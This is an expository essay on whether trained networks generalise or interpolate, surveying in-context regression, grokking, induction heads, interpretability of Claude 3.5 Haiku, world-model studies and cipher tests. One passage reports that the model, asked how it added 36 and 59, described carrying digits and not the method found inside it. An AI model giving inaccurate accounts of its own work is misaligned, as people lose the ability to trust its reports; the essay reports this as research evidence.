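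A version with one weight shows the difference. Suppose the stored tasks have weights of 1 and −1, the new task has a weight of 3, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. If each example has an input of 1 and a target of 3, the estimates are:

| Examples in the prompt | Memoriser | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The memoriser finds the closest stored task and can't go beyond it, however many examples the prompt contains.

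With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the memoriser, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to do better than the memoriser on new tasks and slightly worse on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues then varied the amount of training while keeping the number of tasks fixed. More training made the network's predictions more like the memoriser's when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and more like those of ridge regression when it was above.

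When trained on 32,768 tasks, the network did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, including tasks midway between pairs of training tasks. The memoriser, which stored the same training tasks, did much worse. The training set was still sparse, since a grid of 32,768 points in eight dimensions would have fewer than four points along each axis.

The network might still have been averaging over stored tasks, with each task stored imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each stored task in the memoriser with a cloud of similar tasks, and setting the width of the clouds to whatever worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this modified memoriser, which is strong evidence against local averaging over training tasks, at least in this setting.

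The threshold also grew much more slowly with the number of weights than the curse of dimensionality would imply. It was roughly 16,000 tasks for eight weights, 33,000 for sixteen and 66,000 for thirty-two. Arranged in a grid with one axis for each of the thirty-two weights, 66,000 tasks would come to fewer than two per axis. When Raventós and colleagues trained the network on about a million tasks, its predictions stayed close to ridge regression as the number of weights grew, while the memoriser's moved further away.

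The training loss can't explain why the network generalised, because the memoriser had a lower loss. Something else about the network or its training must have favoured regression. Adding a penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold, which fits a bias towards simple rules, though it also made the network less accurate. Making a small network larger raised the threshold.

The new tasks were still weighted sums, with weights drawn from the same bell curve as those of the training tasks. The experiment shows that a network can learn a method that covers a whole family of tasks from a small sample of it, but not that the network could handle a different family.

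### Later versions of the experiment

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same change from memorising to generalising in three tasks: regression again, estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a sequence of draws, and sorting items into two classes.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memoriser is more accurate on the training data, but it grows more complex with each task it stores, while the general method stays the same size. The memoriser's extra accuracy therefore makes up for its complexity only when there are few tasks. Their formula for this trade-off has three adjustable constants and closely predicted the networks' outputs across a wide range of conditions.

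The formula depends on how complex each method is, which they measured by the compressed size of a program that carries it out. In three of the classification conditions, this measure gave poor predictions until they multiplied the size of the general method's program by five. So the experiments are better evidence for some trade-off of this kind than for any particular definition of simplicity.

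Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute one of the original conclusions. Raventós and colleagues had found that networks above the threshold kept moving towards ridge regression as training continued. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression runs, such networks moved towards both ridge regression and the memoriser at the same time, but faster towards the memoriser. Wurgaft and colleagues suspect that networks above the threshold would memorise too with enough training.

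Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer a possible resolution in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and varied the number of sets of probabilities that generated the sequences. They found evidence for two thresholds in this number. Below the lower one, the network never learned the best general method. Between the two, it learned that method and later replaced it with memorised sets of probabilities. Above the upper threshold, it appears to go on generalising indefinitely. The time before memorisation grew steeply as the number of sets approached the upper threshold, so researchers using a training run of ordinary length could easily mistake temporary generalisation for permanent generalisation.

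The spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the training tasks came from a cap around one pole of a sphere and the test tasks from close to the opposite pole. Networks solved the test tasks once the cap extended about 120° from its centre, whatever the number of dimensions. The nearest possible training task was then still about 55° away. Networks trained on a narrower cap learned a specialised method that failed on the far side.

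Whether the measure of similarity is learned also affects generalization. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner with one that learns its own features. Training on more varied tasks made the kernel learner better at unseen tasks but less accurate on the training tasks. For the feature learner, it mainly improved performance on unseen tasks.

### Why success should vary by subject

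When coverage is sparse, a language model's accuracy on new strings therefore depends on how well its inductive bias suits the subject and whether the training text is varied enough to make the general rule a better solution than memorised cases. We should expect the same model to be reliable in some subjects and unreliable in others.

Grammar is a favourable case for generalising from sparse data, because a few constructions recur in almost every sentence and combine in regular ways. Arithmetic has an even simpler structure, but a model has to find the intermediate steps. The archive.org address that DeLong asked for doesn't follow from any general rule, so a model that hasn't stored it can only guess or look it up, however good its inductive bias.

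Scaling exponents also differ by subject. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data-scaling exponent of about 0.54 for a chemistry model. That implies about seven dimensions by the 4/d formula, and halving the reducible loss would take less than four times as much data, compared with 1,500 times at an exponent of 0.095. The low dimension was inferred from the exponent, not measured separately, so the comparison shows that the models improve at different rates but not why.

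A model's reliability can also vary within a single subject. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* argues that networks often learn real regularities as many separate pieces, each reliable within a limited range, rather than as a few general principles. A model might then apply a rule correctly to one kind of problem and fail on another that a person would regard as the same.

In the regression experiments, researchers could count the tasks and calculate what each method would predict. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is much less clear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. We therefore can't use their threshold to predict which of a language model's abilities come from a general method and which from stored cases.

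## What has been found inside trained networks

A network's outputs often don't show whether it averages over training examples or follows a procedure that also works far from them. But researchers can read every number the network computes on the way to an answer, and in a field called mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out what those numbers do.

Millière and Buckner distinguish two kinds of evidence. In decoding, researchers train a simple formula to predict a fact from the network's internal numbers, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the formula works, the information is present, but the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the internal numbers and check whether the output changes accordingly. For example, when researchers erased the information about singular and plural, models got worse at matching verbs to subjects in phrases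 like "The keys to the cabinet are", so the models had been using that information.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of twelve. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

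The network soon got every training pair right, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes A = 270° and 5 becomes B = 150°. Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum without adding the numbers directly:

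cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The network then gives each candidate answer, at angle C, the score

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

| Candidate | Angle C | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 0.87 |
| 2 | 60° | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90° | 0.87 |
| 8 | 240° | −1.00 |

The correct answer, 2, has the highest score. With 113 numbers, though, the answers on either side of the correct one would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. The network widens the gap by using five circles at once and adding up the scores. Each step of 1 is a turn of 44.6° on one circle and a larger turn on the other four. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its two neighbours about −2 each.

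Averaging over similar training pairs would fail at this task. Each number is a separate token, so before training, 9 is no closer to 10 than to 3. The pairs most similar to (9, 5) are those that match it in one place, such as (9, 7) or (2, 5), and none of them has the same answer, because changing only one number always changes the sum. On a twelve-hour clock there are 143 other pairs. The right answer, 2, belongs to 11 of them, all of which differ from (9, 5) in both places. Each wrong answer belongs to 12, two of which match (9, 5) in one place. An average over all 143 pairs that gave closer ones more weight would therefore make 2 the least likely answer.

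Averaging the answers for pairs that are close on the number line can give the wrong answer. The correct answer for (6, 5) is 11, but the answers for (5, 5), (7, 5), (6, 4) and (6, 6) are 10, 0, 10 and 0, which average 5. Averaging would work if pairs counted as similar whenever their sums agreed, but measuring similarity that way requires doing the addition first. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that networks whose internal features stay fixed during training don't show this delayed generalisation on modular tasks. Such networks are kernel methods with a fixed measure of similarity.

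Several interventions support the explanation in terms of angles. Removing the frequency of any one of the five circles from the network's output made its predictions significantly worse. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with the trigonometric formulas that approximated them, accuracy didn't change.

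This is a nearly complete explanation of a network that learned a general procedure from a minority of the cases. But the task is tiny and has one exact rule, and networks don't always learn the same procedure for it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found that transformers learn one of two methods for modular addition. The Clock method resembles the way people read a clock, while the Pizza method is unfamiliar but understandable.

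### A rule for copying from the context

Larger language models contain an even simpler procedure. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the context, and A now appears again, the model raises the probability of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues call the parts responsible induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An attention head is one of the smoothers that a network runs side by side in each layer, and this procedure needs two of them in different layers. The earlier head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The later head attends to positions whose record matches the current token and copies the token there.

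Take the nonsense context "zib fal nup zib". Suppose that a matching record scores 6 and everything else scores 0. The attention formula gives these weights:

| Token | Token before it | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| zib | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| fal | zib | 6 | 0.993 |
| nup | fal | 0 | 0.002 |
| zib | nup | 0 | 0.002 |

The model therefore predicts "fal". This is kernel smoothing over the prompt, and also a rule that works for any tokens. The model learned to predict repetition during training, but it could not have learned from any training text that "fal" follows "zib".

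Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens. They also propose that many of these heads complete a pattern even when the earlier token is only similar to the current one, which they call a "nearest neighbor" version. If they are right, much of what a model picks up from its prompt comes from interpolating between items in the prompt, using a measure of similarity learned in training.

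It is less certain how much of in-context learning depends on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that the heads form early in training, at the same time as the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced that ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports switching off all induction heads in models somewhat larger than those small ones. Models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could then only guess at the next token in artificial sequences, while a model of 3 billion parameters got much worse but still did better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

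### A rhyme prepared in advance

Researchers at Anthropic studied how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, writes rhyming couplets. Cunningham wrote about this work, and DeLong objected to it. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model, with 30 million "features" that each tend to be active for a recognisable concept. They used it to form hypotheses, then tested these by changing the original model.

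Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the end of the line to suit "habit" instead.

They also inserted words that the model had not prepared. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the features for "green" inserted at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light". In 25 randomly chosen poems, inserting "green" or "rabbit" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the researchers tried the same kind of change at each position, and it affected the last word only when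 made at the line break.

So the model computes something about the end of the line before it starts the line, and that affects the words in between. A model that continued each string only as similar strings had continued might also produce rhyming couplets, but that account doesn't predict a separate, replaceable state for the final word. It is less clear how often this happens. The researchers found prepared words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always prepare one.

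### DeLong's question about why

DeLong accepts that there are "interesting things about the 'how'" in this research, but he wants to know "the 'why'". He also thinks talk of brains corrupts even the findings about how the model works.

If "why" means why training produces a particular mechanism, the rhyme experiments don't answer him, because they examine a finished model. But other interpretability work does address this. Nanda and colleagues followed their network through training and found three stages:

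1. For the first 1,400 or so passes, the network memorised its training pairs.
2. Until about pass 9,400, the circular method gradually took over on those same pairs, although accuracy on new pairs barely moved.
3. By about pass 14,000, the network had shed what it had memorised, and accuracy on new pairs shot up.

They attribute the change to weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. Memorising the pairs takes larger parameters than the circular method, so once both solve the training pairs, the penalty favours the circular method. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks never generalised. This explanation appeals to inductive bias, the point on which DeLong's argument needed more evidence.

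Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues give a similar answer for the copying rule in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They proved that, in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, training moves the parameters only within a 19-dimensional space. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for an induction head appearing. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

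DeLong may instead be referring to why the output is good or bad, which he explains by interpolation and the shape of the training data. But interpolation is a claim about how the model computes its output. A network that adds by rotating angles isn't averaging over similar sums, so findings about the mechanism can show that his explanation is wrong for a given task.

His complaint about vocabulary is easier to answer, because the rhyme result can be described without mental terms. At the line break, the model computes a state that raises the probability of a word several tokens later, and replacing that state changes both that word and the words leading up to it. A theory of how language models work has to explain this result whether or not it is called "planning".

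### Arithmetic by many small rules

The same Anthropic researchers looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the size of the answer, in this case at about 92. Another set uses only the last digits and works like a lookup table in which 6 and 9 give an answer ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, rather than adding the columns and carrying.

A rough estimate and an exact last digit can together give an exact answer. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with a given last digit, so the last digit determines the answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits, so the model has split a large function into parts small enough to learn.

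The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one list of scientific references, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one instead of the method they had found inside it, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it computed the sum.

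In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found an even more fragmented method, which they call a "bag of heuristics", in four other language models, the largest of which was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is active when the answer lies between 150 and 180, as it does for "226 − 68 =", and raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as the first number being even.

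To see how such rules can pick out one answer, suppose that three of them apply to this problem:

| Rule about the answer | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|
| It lies between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| It also ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 158 |

Real neurons add to scores and don't strictly exclude anything, but overlapping rules can narrow the choice in the same way.

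In the smaller Llama 3, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a particular problem brought accuracy close to zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered accuracy much less.

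More rules applied when the model was wrong than when it was right, although the researchers had expected too few to apply. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave slightly less support to the right answer, partly because some neurons don't respond to every case they should. Column addition, carried out correctly, doesn't have this weakness.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use many partial rules rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Their evidence for these rules is strong, since they could tell from the problem alone which neurons mattered. But they chose models that treat each number up to some limit (1,000 for Llama 3) as one token. Such a model has no separate digits to line up in columns, and they accept that models which read one digit at a time might work differently. *Clustering and Alignment* mentions a study by Quirke and Barez in which transformers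 split the addition of longer numbers into parallel streams, one for each digit.

The distinction between a heuristic and an algorithm is also less sharp than it sounds. The last-digit table in Claude is a small memorised rule, but it is correct for every pair of whole numbers. Zhou and colleagues found that pre-trained models further trained on arithmetic use periodic features for addition, which resemble the circles in Nanda's network. Nikankin and colleagues regard these features as part of a larger and messier mechanism.

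### Game boards inside a network

A network can also have an accurate representation of something and use it badly. Researchers have studied this with games and maps, where they know the correct representation in advance.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. A representation of the board is useful for predicting moves because the legal moves depend on where all the discs are, and many different sequences lead to the same position. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) counts this study among the causal studies of learned world representations, along with later ones on mazes. How well a simple decoder can recover the board depends on how researchers label the discs. Nanda and others got different results when they labelled each disc by its colour and when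 they labelled it by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

Other findings suggest that an internal representation of the board does not fully explain how Othello networks choose moves. Nikankin and colleagues mention a study which found that such a network picks legal moves using many separate heuristics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested which distinctions Othello models rely on when they learn something new.

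In one method, researchers give every board position a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network further on a few labelled games, look at the labels it predicts for other games, and repeat this with many random labellings. If the network generalises by board position, two games that lead to the same board should get the same label, and games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. In practice, the networks tended to group games by which moves were legal next, so they had difficulty telling apart different boards with the same legal moves.

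This shows that when the networks learned a new task, they relied more on the information they had needed for predicting the next move. They may still have a representation of the board.

### The taxi driver's map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. The most accurate network, trained on random walks, made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes was tangled and included streets with physically impossible orientations.

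The researchers also tested whether occasional errors could make a good map look this tangled. They added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. The network also did much worse when they kept forcing it to make detours. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

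Beckmann and colleagues examined the same network and came to a different conclusion. For each of 4,516 intersections, they averaged the network's internal vectors over the times when the taxi was there. Using these averages, they could identify the taxi's intersection from the network's vector at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections tested.

They then tested whether the network used this information. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector and added the vector of another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the move that would have been right from the new location. It never chose that move without the change, and it chose it in only 8% of cases when they used the vectors of random intersections.

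The network represented the streets too, though less accurately. Given the vector for an intersection and a legal move, a simple formula picked out the correct next intersection 89% of the time. The network also represented the direction to the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this representation, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

They traced the illegal turns to how the network stores this information. The vectors for thousands of intersections share a small part of its internal space, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the vector of a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the network makes a turn that would have been legal there. Intersections with the same legal moves mostly have similar vectors, so many of these mix-ups don't cause illegal turns. A network can therefore have an accurate map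 and still group intersections by legal moves, which Vafa and colleagues took as a sign of a missing world model.

Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. It raised success on detours only from 63% to 72%, so losing track of position explains some of those failures but evidently not all. The control with random errors may also have been too easy, since the network confuses particular intersections rather than making errors at random.

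The failures do fit one part of the sceptical view. The position signal weakened sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of situations in training and 5.4% in the test of long rides. A network can have a general map and still be unreliable where training examples are rare.

Whether it has a map at all depends on what it trained on. Beckmann and colleagues compared three of Vafa's networks:

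| Training routes | Intersections identified | Streets recovered | Rides without illegal turns | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 13% | 24% | 72% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 17% | 12% | 75% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89% | 92% | 63% |

The network trained on plain shortest paths was smaller than the other two, but those two matched each other in size and training time. Random walks cover the city in far more varied ways, which seems to have made learning the map more useful. The original pessimism holds up well here, because the networks trained on more efficient routes made mostly legal turns despite having learned hardly any of the map.

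### Planets without gravity

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't trained on. They then trained it further on a small set of examples showing the force on a planet at each point.

According to Newton, that force points towards the star and falls with the square of the distance. The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers used a program to find the formula that best matched its predictions, the formula did not resemble Newton's law, and it changed depending on which solar systems they used. They conclude that the network had learned task-specific rules.

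Accurate orbits don't require a concept of force. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A network could fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue along it. To use Newton's method, it would need only the last two positions and the acceleration due to gravity:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

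Suppose a planet is at (1, 0), was at (0.98, −0.20) one step earlier, and has an acceleration of 1 towards the star at (0, 0). With a time step of 0.2, the formula gives the next position as (2 − 0.98 − 0.04, 0.20), or (0.98, 0.20), which is correct for its circular orbit. Continuing the ellipse would give the same point, so we can't tell from the prediction alone which method was used.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the way Vafa and colleagues presented the data made Newton's method hard to learn. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made every interval a separate token. Nothing in the tokens showed which intervals were close to each other, so the network had to learn this. Liu and colleagues found that it had done so only roughly. When they plotted a circular orbit using the network's own vectors for positions, it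 broke up into four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately calculate distances, which it needs to calculate the force.

They gave their own networks coordinates directly instead of tokens, and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With a long context, these networks fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. Limiting the context to the most recent positions led them to represent forces instead.

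This explains the original failure better than a general inability to learn physics does. It also shows that the outcome depends on inductive bias, since the same kind of network learned one method or the other depending on the length of its context. But Liu and colleagues chose the short context because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two recent positions. Their result shows that a transformer can learn a force law when its design suits the problem, but not that ordinary training on text would produce one.

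### Algorithms are functions too

None of these results contradicts DeLong's premise that a trained model is a function. Nanda's network assigns one list of scores to each of 12,769 pairs, so one could write the whole function as a table. The network gave the same answers on the training pairs when it had memorised them as it did later, when it was rotating angles, but only the later method extends to new pairs.

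The results do bear on his claim that the function works by interpolation. The claim is false for modular addition, unless one defines similarity by the sum itself, and misleading for induction heads, which average over the prompt rather than the training text. It better fits the taxi that gets lost in rarely visited situations and the arithmetic rules that each cover a limited range of numbers. Language models contain both general procedures and local rules, and sometimes use both in a single sum, so one has to check task by task whether a model interpolates. Whether a function that runs such procedures could also have a mind depends on how descriptions at different levels relate, which a circuit diagram alone can't settle.

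## How models behave on altered and unfamiliar tasks

If a language model succeeds by local interpolation, it should do worse on a version of a task that is rarer in the training text, even if that version is no harder. Its mistakes should also look like answers to more common questions. A model that had learned a general method should do about equally well on the common and rare versions.

### Common and rare ciphers

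A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "cat" becomes "ecv". Anyone who can undo a shift of 3 can undo a shift of 2, but some shifts are more common in text than others. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and tutorials on ciphers mostly use a shift of 1 or Julius Caesar's shift of 3.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode sentences written in shift ciphers, using all 25 possible shifts. Each prompt stated the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% at every other shift, including 2% at a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at a shift of 13 and none at any other shift.

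They found similar gaps between common and rare versions of other tasks:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin, which adds "-ay" to words | 39% | The same rules with "-uv" | 13% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

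The models' trouble with ciphers doesn't seem to come from reading tokens rather than letters. Both models spelled a list of 1,000 single-token words almost perfectly, and tokenization can't explain why a shift of 2 is so much harder than a shift of 3.

The mistakes only partly fit the prediction. GPT-4 decoded one sentence, "But this time, there may also be another reason", as "Say what you, think and then be silent". It produced ordinary English words, kept the comma in the same place, and matched the lengths of six of the first seven words. In the arithmetic task, though, GPT-4 answered 457.6 for an input of 328. The correct answer was 490.2, and the Fahrenheit formula gives 622.4, so GPT-4 had not simply used the familiar function.

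McCoy and colleagues also varied how probable the correct answer was as English text. They took sentences from news articles, replaced some words with unlikely ones ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences but only 13% of the least probable. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it got 97% and 53% right.

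A model with an error-prone method and strong expectations about English would also make more mistakes on improbable sentences. Suppose a model is decoding a cipher in which the word after "Are" is "dogs". Judging by its imperfect decoding of the letters, "dogs" is 20 times as likely as "they", but in English "they" is 100 times as likely as "dogs" after "Are". Combining the two gives odds of 5 to 1 for "they", which is the wrong word. If the model could decode the letters without error, its expectations about English wouldn't change its answer.

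### Newer models on the same ciphers

OpenAI trained its o1 model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of their tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare version, with 99.9% accuracy. But when they made the tasks harder, o1 did worse on the rare versions. When every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list alphabetically more reliably than in reverse. It also decoded shift ciphers less accurately with a shift of 12 than with the more common 13, but only when the answer was an improbable sentence.

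The probability of the answer still mattered a great deal. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on improbable answers and on the rare versions of some tasks, including the acronym task, where its accuracy was nearly perfect on both the common and rare versions.

In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested 18 models on 625 enciphered words, 25 at each shift. A model that could undo only the three common shifts would score at most 12%. GPT-4o scored 79.5%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, scored 98.4%. The words each had seven letters and are common online, so the test was easier than decoding whole sentences. Even so, o3-mini must have decoded nearly all the words at the rare shifts too, which is hard to explain if it depends on having seen many examples of each shift.

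Familiarity still shapes what newer models guess when they can't work out the answer. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.1 had to decipher and translate text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French. The cipher was a more general kind of substitution, with so many possible keys that solving it normally takes a lot of text. Failure is therefore not surprising, but GPT-5.1 consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. When the text was in a non-Latin script, it claimed that someone had mapped English words or characters onto that script.

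Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, explain that shift ciphers suit this kind of test because larger shifts require more steps but do not appear more often online. Researchers can therefore separate difficulty from familiarity, which few ordinary tasks allow.

### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Most tests of generalisation change a task's inputs, but Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, they altered an assumption behind each of eleven tasks, kept the general procedure the same, and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. For example, the models had to run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and add two-digit numbers in bases other than ten.

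*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of 14 + 57 in base 8. The method is the same as in base ten, except that a column carries at eight. The right-hand column is 4 + 7, or eleven, which is one eight and three units, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The left-hand column is then 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 73. In base ten it would be 71.

A model might fail because it ignored the instruction about the base, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question for each task to check that the model understood the new rule. For arithmetic, they asked for the whole number after a given one. In base 9, for example, the number after 18 is 20.

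The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general ability but often rely on procedures that work only under the usual rules.

Those procedures need not be averages over similar examples. A pocket calculator has no training examples and adds every pair of decimal numbers correctly, yet it would give 71 for this sum. The table of last digits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku is also right for all whole numbers in base ten, but for 4 and 7 it gives a last digit of 1, while base 8 needs 3. So the drop shows that a model's method is tied to base ten, but not whether the method covers all decimal sums or only those near its training data. Looking at the errors would help, because a model using a decimal table should be right whenever no column carries in base 8, since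 those sums are the same in both bases.

Two later papers explain the drop differently. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes such failures to training data that mostly cover questions about the world as it is. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) proposes that models extrapolate from what they learned in training, guided by the prompt. This proposal allows for both the drop and the better-than-chance scores, but it doesn't predict the size of either because it doesn't specify how far the prompt can guide a model.

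Newer models can often apply a changed assumption. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of question. An "interventional" question only requires running a program, such as working out what a program that adds 7 to its input prints for 5. The second kind requires inferring something hidden first. For example, if a program adds a hidden number and printed 10 when the input was 3, one must infer that the hidden number is 7 to say what it would have printed for 5. The paper reports that two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were nearly perfect on interventional coding questions but got less than half of the second kind right. The second kind is probably rarer in training text, but it also takes an extra step, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of familiarity alone.

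Rewording has a similar effect on school arithmetic. For the GSM-Symbolic test, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned word problems into templates, changed the names and numbers, and in one version added irrelevant remarks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites the test as evidence that distracting phrases can substantially lower accuracy. For example, a problem might read, "Maya picked 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. Four of Tuesday's were small. How many did she pick?" The answer is 27, but most textbook problems require every number given, so a model that follows that pattern might subtract the 4 and answer 23.

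The local-interpolation account explains this mistake better than it explains the base-8 result. The remark about small apples does not change the calculation, so it should not affect a general method for solving such problems, provided the method includes working out which facts matter. But people are also misled by irrelevant numbers, so Mirzadeh and colleagues' result needs a comparison with people before it can count as a difference between models and minds.

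### Models trained from scratch on letter puzzles

Nobody knows exactly what most commercial models were trained on, so it is hard to be sure that a task is unfamiliar to them. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, on strings of letters. One operation shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate step.

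The models were right every time on combinations from their training data. Zhao and colleagues then trained models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. Accuracy was 0.01%, because the final answer was almost always wrong even though the intermediate step was always right. For ABCD, the correct sequence is BCDA, then CDAB. A model that instead applies the similar combination of moving the first letter and then shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet gets BCDA right but then writes OPQN.

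In another test, they trained a model on the two different operations in one order and tested it in the reverse order, which gives the same result. The model gave the right final answer every time but never the right intermediate step, because it carried out the operations in the order it was trained on, regardless of the prompt. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tried to add or drop letters to get back to four.

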